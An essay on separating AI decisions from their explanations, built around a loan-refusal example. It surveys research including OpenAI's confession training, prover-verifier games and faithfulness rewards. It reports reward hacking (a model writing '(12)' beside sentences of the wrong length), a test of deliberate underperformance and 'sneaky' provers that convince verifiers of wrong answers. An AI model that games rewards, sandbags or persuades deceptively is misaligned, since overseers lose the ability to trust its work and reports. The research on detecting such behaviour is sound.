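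The copy is a separate explainer because it is a distinct system and takes no part in the refusal, but it is more similar to the decision-maker than an unrelated model would be. *Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2024) ranks trained explainers by how much privileged access they have to the model they explain. Explainers with a completely different design have the least, those that share the decision-maker's design or starting weights have more, and models that reason directly about themselves have the most.

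A win for A would be a reason not to build the explainer from an unrelated model, but it would hardly be a reason to let the lender's model explain itself. If the loan officer has privileged access to his reasons, he can't give that access to anyone else, because nobody can copy him. But any such advantage a language model has is in its weights, and anyone who holds them can use it. A regulator could copy the lending model, train the copy on tests of the regulator's own choosing, and question it without the lender present.

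Li's definition of privileged access similarly requires a model to describe itself better than a rival that has the same training and computing resources and can see the model's inputs and outputs. She adds this condition because a rival could also simulate the model and observe the result, so a model that did only this to describe itself would have no special access.

A regulator can copy the model only if it can get the weights. Many lenders would rent a model from an AI company and never hold the weights, so the regulator would need the AI company's cooperation.

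The copy may also share the original's blind spots. An unrelated model might detect what the copy misses, so the lender could use both and settle any disagreement between them by running the original again.

The copy also goes out of date. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues taught Qwen to answer nonsense questions about invented things. That version explained its answers correctly 90.5% of the time, although none of its training explanations had been about nonsense. A version that had learned to explain but had never seen the nonsense questions predicted those answers no better than chance. The lender would therefore need a new copy each time it updated its model, and would have to keep the old ones. If a woman complained in July about a refusal in March, her explanation would have to come from the copy made for March's model.

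## Whether separating the two tasks makes explanations more honest

A copy of the lender's model may have as much information about the original's decisions as the original does. Two arguments for leaving explanation to the copy, or to another separate explainer, would hold even if both had the same information. The first is that having to explain a decision can change it, and the second is that anyone rewarded for a decision has a reason to describe it favourably.

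### Explaining can change the decision

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. According to MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, each student tasted five jams, which the experimenters had chosen to cover a range of quality. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The ratings of the students who wrote about their major correlated with the experts' at 0.55, but the ratings of those who had explained their tastes correlated at only 0.11.

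One suggested cause is that people looking for reasons find the ones that are easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and give them too much weight. A loan officer who knows he must write a letter explaining his decision might give too much weight to an applicant's debts for the same reason.

The jam experiment is often grouped with a different claim, that people make better complex decisions when they are distracted. In an early study of that claim, 60% of people chose the best of four cars after a distraction, compared with 25% after careful thought. Many researchers failed to repeat the result, and an experiment with almost 400 people found no benefit from distraction. These later studies didn't test the effect of giving reasons, so they are not evidence for or against the jam result. The jam experiment itself had a small sample of 49 students, and most of them tasted all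 five jams before explaining any, so they may have forgotten what the first ones were like. Five people in an early version explained each jam straight after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Wilson and Schooler claimed only that introspection *can* make decisions worse, based on this study and another of 243 students' preferences among college courses. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) added that a change of attitude isn't harmful in itself, since the new attitude might be better informed, although they thought it could have bad consequences. The woman who wants a loan might welcome such a change. The lender's policy forbids the use of postcodes, so the officer can't cite hers in a letter. If he had to write his reasons first and found that her debts looked tolerable once written down, he might approve her loan.

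The jam experiment is also weak evidence that having to explain a decision makes the explanation less honest. The students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had just written. The students may only have wanted to look consistent, but if the reasons did shape the ratings, writing them would have made the decision worse and the explanation more faithful, because the stated reasons were the real ones.

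Asking a language model for an explanation can also change its answer, and Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which the request made answers less accurate. They argue that a faithful explanation has to be kept separate from the decision. Their opinion paper reports no new experiment, but the lender can easily separate the two by recording its model's decision first and then asking for the explanation in a new conversation, when the request can no longer affect the decision.

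That requires only a change of timing, not a second system. It works less well for the officer, who knows while reading an application that he will have to write a letter. A separate explainer could write the letter for him, which would protect his judgement whether it is good or prejudiced.

### Auditors who depended on the polluters

The argument from incentives has better evidence, though it comes from factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to have an outside firm audit them every year. The auditors measure emissions on three visits and report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules limited a firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and the regulator could decertify inaccurate auditors. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

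In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants over two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a flat fee from a common pool. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. From the start of the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy in these checks.

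The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same agencies to a random sample of them to see how far their auditors' reports could be trusted:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed a plant within the limit | 29% | about 6% |
| Auditors' readings compared with the repeat readings | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than under the old system |
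| Plants' actual pollution in a later survey | Comparison group | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

Many of the false reports put a plant just below the legal limit, perhaps because that attracted less attention than a spotless result. Some auditors probably did not take all the readings, since for most plants the usual price of an audit was less than the estimated cost of doing one properly.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's reports on the two groups of plants, so it didn't come only from the new system attracting more honest auditors. The drop in pollution came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

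Under the old system, the auditors had no part in running the plant, but this separation was not enough while the plant could replace an auditor it disliked. A lender that chooses and pays its own explainer would create much the same problem, because the explainer's firm would soon learn that it gets repeat business by writing letters about debts.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some evidence that paying for accuracy had a separate benefit in the second year, though this evidence doesn't come from the random assignment. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. An important difference for loans is that an inspector can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again, but nobody can measure the officer's motive.

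### A report graded only for honesty

With a machine, engineers can set the incentives directly. In reinforcement learning, they give a model a numerical reward for each output and adjust the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. A model trained this way sometimes learns to produce answers that get high rewards from the scoring program without being good.

Researchers at OpenAI responded by asking the model for a second output, which they call a confession. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that the model first does its task and receives the usual reward. It then lists what a good answer should have achieved, reports whether its own answer did so, and mentions any doubts or conflicts. Another model judges this report and rewards it only for honesty. A model that cheated on the task and admits it therefore keeps the reward for cheating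 and earns another for the admission.

The same model could try to fool the second judge too, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be easier. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating is more likely to be rewarded. If a false report would also fool the confession judge half the time, an honest report is more likely to be rewarded as long as the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time. The judge should be likely to do so, because the model can point to the line where it cheated and the judge only has to check that line.

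One test of this used a judge that was bad at counting. The task was to write sentences of specified lengths, such as 12 words and then 18. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence of some other length, and the judge got worse at noticing failures as training went on. The same weak judge graded the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In one example, the model admitted that it had labelled its sentences but hadn't met the counts.

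In later tests on other kinds of misbehaviour, training generally made models more likely to admit a failure outright instead of saying that they weren't sure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, which measured whether a model deliberately did badly to avoid a consequence of doing well. Most of the apparent failures were borderline, because the models admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why. That is a serious omission if the explanation is meant to give the model's reasons.

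Two of the limits that Barak and colleagues report apply to the loan case. Confessions were more likely to be false when the model had been confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose, and the officer, who believes what he says about debts, is confused in this way. Confessions were also designed to report wrongdoing, not what had influenced an answer. On tests that asked whether a hint or a bias had affected an answer, a monitoring program often did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. A confession might therefore reveal that the lending model had broken a rule it knew about but miss the effect of a postcode on its decision.

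The human counterpart would be to promise the officer that nothing he says about his reasons will affect his pay or his job. This could help if he knew the postcode had influenced him and was hiding it, but it would do little if he sincerely believed the debts were his reason.

Confessions separate the two rewards, but the same network still does both tasks, so training it to confess adjusts the weights it also uses to decide.

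### The price of a convincing answer

When one output has to both solve a problem and explain the solution to people, training only for correct answers can make the explanation worse. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model only for getting school mathematics problems right. Its solutions grew longer and became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was right.

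The researchers then trained the model, now called the prover, against a much smaller one, called the verifier, that had to predict whether a solution was correct. The prover had two roles:

- **Helpful.** It earned more for a correct solution that the verifier found convincing.
- **Sneaky.** It earned more for a wrong solution that the verifier found convincing.

In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the prover against it. When playing the sneaky role, the prover generally took longer to succeed in later rounds. People also became quicker and more accurate at checking the helpful solutions, which is encouraging because the prover had trained only against a small model.

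It also made more mistakes than a model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the other model. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a legibility tax, and suggested avoiding it by having one model solve the problem and training another to rewrite the working so that people could check it. They added that pressuring a model to make its own working look good might teach it to hide its intentions.

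Kim and Lee built the two-model version. They trained a solver, then fixed it so that nothing later could change its answers. A second model, the translator, received each solution and rewrote it for a small verifier, as the helpful and sneaky provers had done. The faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky one argued for a wrong answer. On 1,024 new problems, the results were:

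| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model that solves and convinces | 22.3% |

Adding the separate translator barely lowered the score. The benefit is probably smaller than the gap between 56.9% and 22.3%, because the single model couldn't reason privately before writing its solution, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. They didn't test the translations on people and only observed that the translations became shorter and more structured.

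A bigger problem for explanations is that a faithful translation can contain entirely new steps. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, as theirs did 99.8% of the time. Kirchner and colleagues state that a legible solution lets a reader check whether an answer is right, regardless of how the model reached it, so it is a justification. A translator that turned each refusal into a clear letter about debts would be faithful by Kim and Lee's standard, because the letter would still end in a refusal. The old expert-system explainers that built a new argument for a conclusion produced separately had the same fault.

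These experiments support separating the two tasks to protect the decision, but they don't show that separation makes the explanation more honest, because nobody rewarded the translator for honesty.

### One model, rewarded for the truth about itself

Cheah and colleagues did reward faithfulness, without using a second model. They turned the insertion test into a reward for Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The insertions were either random words, such as "secretly" in a story about a man who stays late at the office, or opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The model answered the question, then explained its answer in a separate conversation. It earned a point if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't. Only the explanation earned or lost points, since the answer was already fixed.

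Before this, the researchers had used ordinary training on examples to teach the models to reply yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at it. But when asked to explain their answers, they usually failed to mention the influences they could now detect, and often wrote that the inserted word had made no difference.

Rewarding disclosure worked better. Phi, which measures how well mentions track influence, rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen on random words. For opinions, Cheah and colleagues report 0.66 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen. They report the same opinion figures for the models that had learned only to answer yes or no, which may be a mistake, so the results for random words are safer to rely on.

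The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but hardly at all to new kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama scored only 0.18 on opinions and Qwen showed no transfer to them. Training on opinions didn't help with random words either. A lending model trained to disclose the influence of job titles might therefore fail to disclose the influence of postcodes.

It is also unclear what improved, because Cheah and colleagues listed the insertions that mattered before training and never updated the list. Training may have changed which insertions mattered. They acknowledge that the scores could have risen partly because the models' decisions drifted towards the old list.

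The explanations also became shorter, especially when the model detected no influence, but the models didn't resort to copying out the question.

One model can evidently learn to be more honest about itself, at least about influences like those in its training. But Cheah and colleagues achieved this by separating the explanation from the decision in almost every way except the weights. The explanation came later, in a different conversation, with its own reward. This separation may matter more for honesty than having two models. A second model also protects against changes to the decisions, and someone other than the lender can own it.

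### Explainers who want to please

Opponents of separation can also argue from incentives. A separate explainer has no decision to defend, but if its reward depends on whether its audience likes its explanations, it will become an advocate.

When Kirchner and colleagues dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, it ended up doing so with mostly wrong solutions. They stopped each round once fewer than a fifth of the prover's answers were right. As they retrained the verifier on these solutions, the prover generally took longer to reach that point, and some verifiers eventually withstood a whole training run. An applicant who receives only one letter can't learn from repeated examples in this way. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the models' answers were wrong.

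An explainer that served applicants could be just as bad. If they paid it based on their satisfaction, it might tell all of them that they were refused because of their postcodes. This would be true for the woman in the example. The neighbour on £25,000 might well be happier with that explanation, but it would be false, because the lender would have refused the neighbour at any address.

A better reward would depend on the decision-maker's behaviour and ignore the audience's reaction. Cheah and colleagues' rule can serve for this. Suppose a tester checks three changes to the woman's application: clearing her debts, moving her across the river and raising her income to £40,000. Only the last two change the refusal. An explanation earns a point for each factor that it rightly names or rightly leaves out:

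| Explanation | Debts | Postcode | Income | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your debts are too high" | Wrongly named | Wrongly left out | Wrongly left out | 0 |
| "You needed to earn £36,500" | Rightly left out | Wrongly left out | Rightly named | 2 |
| "You would have got the loan across the river" | Rightly left out | Rightly named | Wrongly left out | 2 |
| "We considered your debts, postcode and income" | Wrongly named | Rightly named | Rightly named | 2 |
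| "Either a different postcode or a higher income would have been enough" | Rightly left out | Rightly named | Rightly named | 3 |

An explanation now loses a point if it omits the factor the lender would most like to leave out, and likewise for the applicant. The fourth explanation is vague but still scores too well, because two of the three factors happened to matter. The tester can correct this by adding factors that don't affect the decision, so that naming every factor no longer scores well. For the same reason, Cheah and colleagues balanced their questions with equal numbers of insertions that made a difference and insertions that didn't.

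Whoever picks the factors to test can strongly influence an explanation's score. If the lender left postcode off the list, "You needed to earn £36,500" would score full marks without mentioning postcode. The tester therefore shouldn't work for the lender. Barak and colleagues concede that confessions have a similar limit, since they may contain honest answers to the questions people ask but nothing about the questions nobody thought of.

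Checking every explanation would be expensive, but random checks can be enough if the penalty is large. If a false explanation is worth £10 to the explainer's firm, and a tester checks one in five and always catches the false ones, the penalty must be more than £50 for false explanations to lose the firm money on average. A flat fee from a common pool, as in Gujarat, would also stop the lender from making a false explanation worth more to the firm by promising it more work.

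Clarity should still be rewarded, since an accurate explanation doesn't help an applicant who can't follow it. One option is to reward clarity only in explanations already judged accurate. Kirchner and colleagues tried a similar rule for mathematics, in which a helpful solution was rewarded for being convincing only if it was correct. Training worked less well under this rule than under one that put more weight on being convincing, though they may not have found the best settings. Kim and Lee gave their translator negative points for a convincing version of a wrong solution. But less convincing versions always lost more, a flat 2 points, so the translator still had some reason to make a wrong answer sound good.

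A tester would have to wait for the officer's later decisions and score the explainer on how well its account predicts them. This scoring rewards the explainer for correctly predicting which applicants he refuses, but gives it little incentive to identify why he avoids the district, because fear of his manager and dislike of the district's residents could lead to the same refusals.
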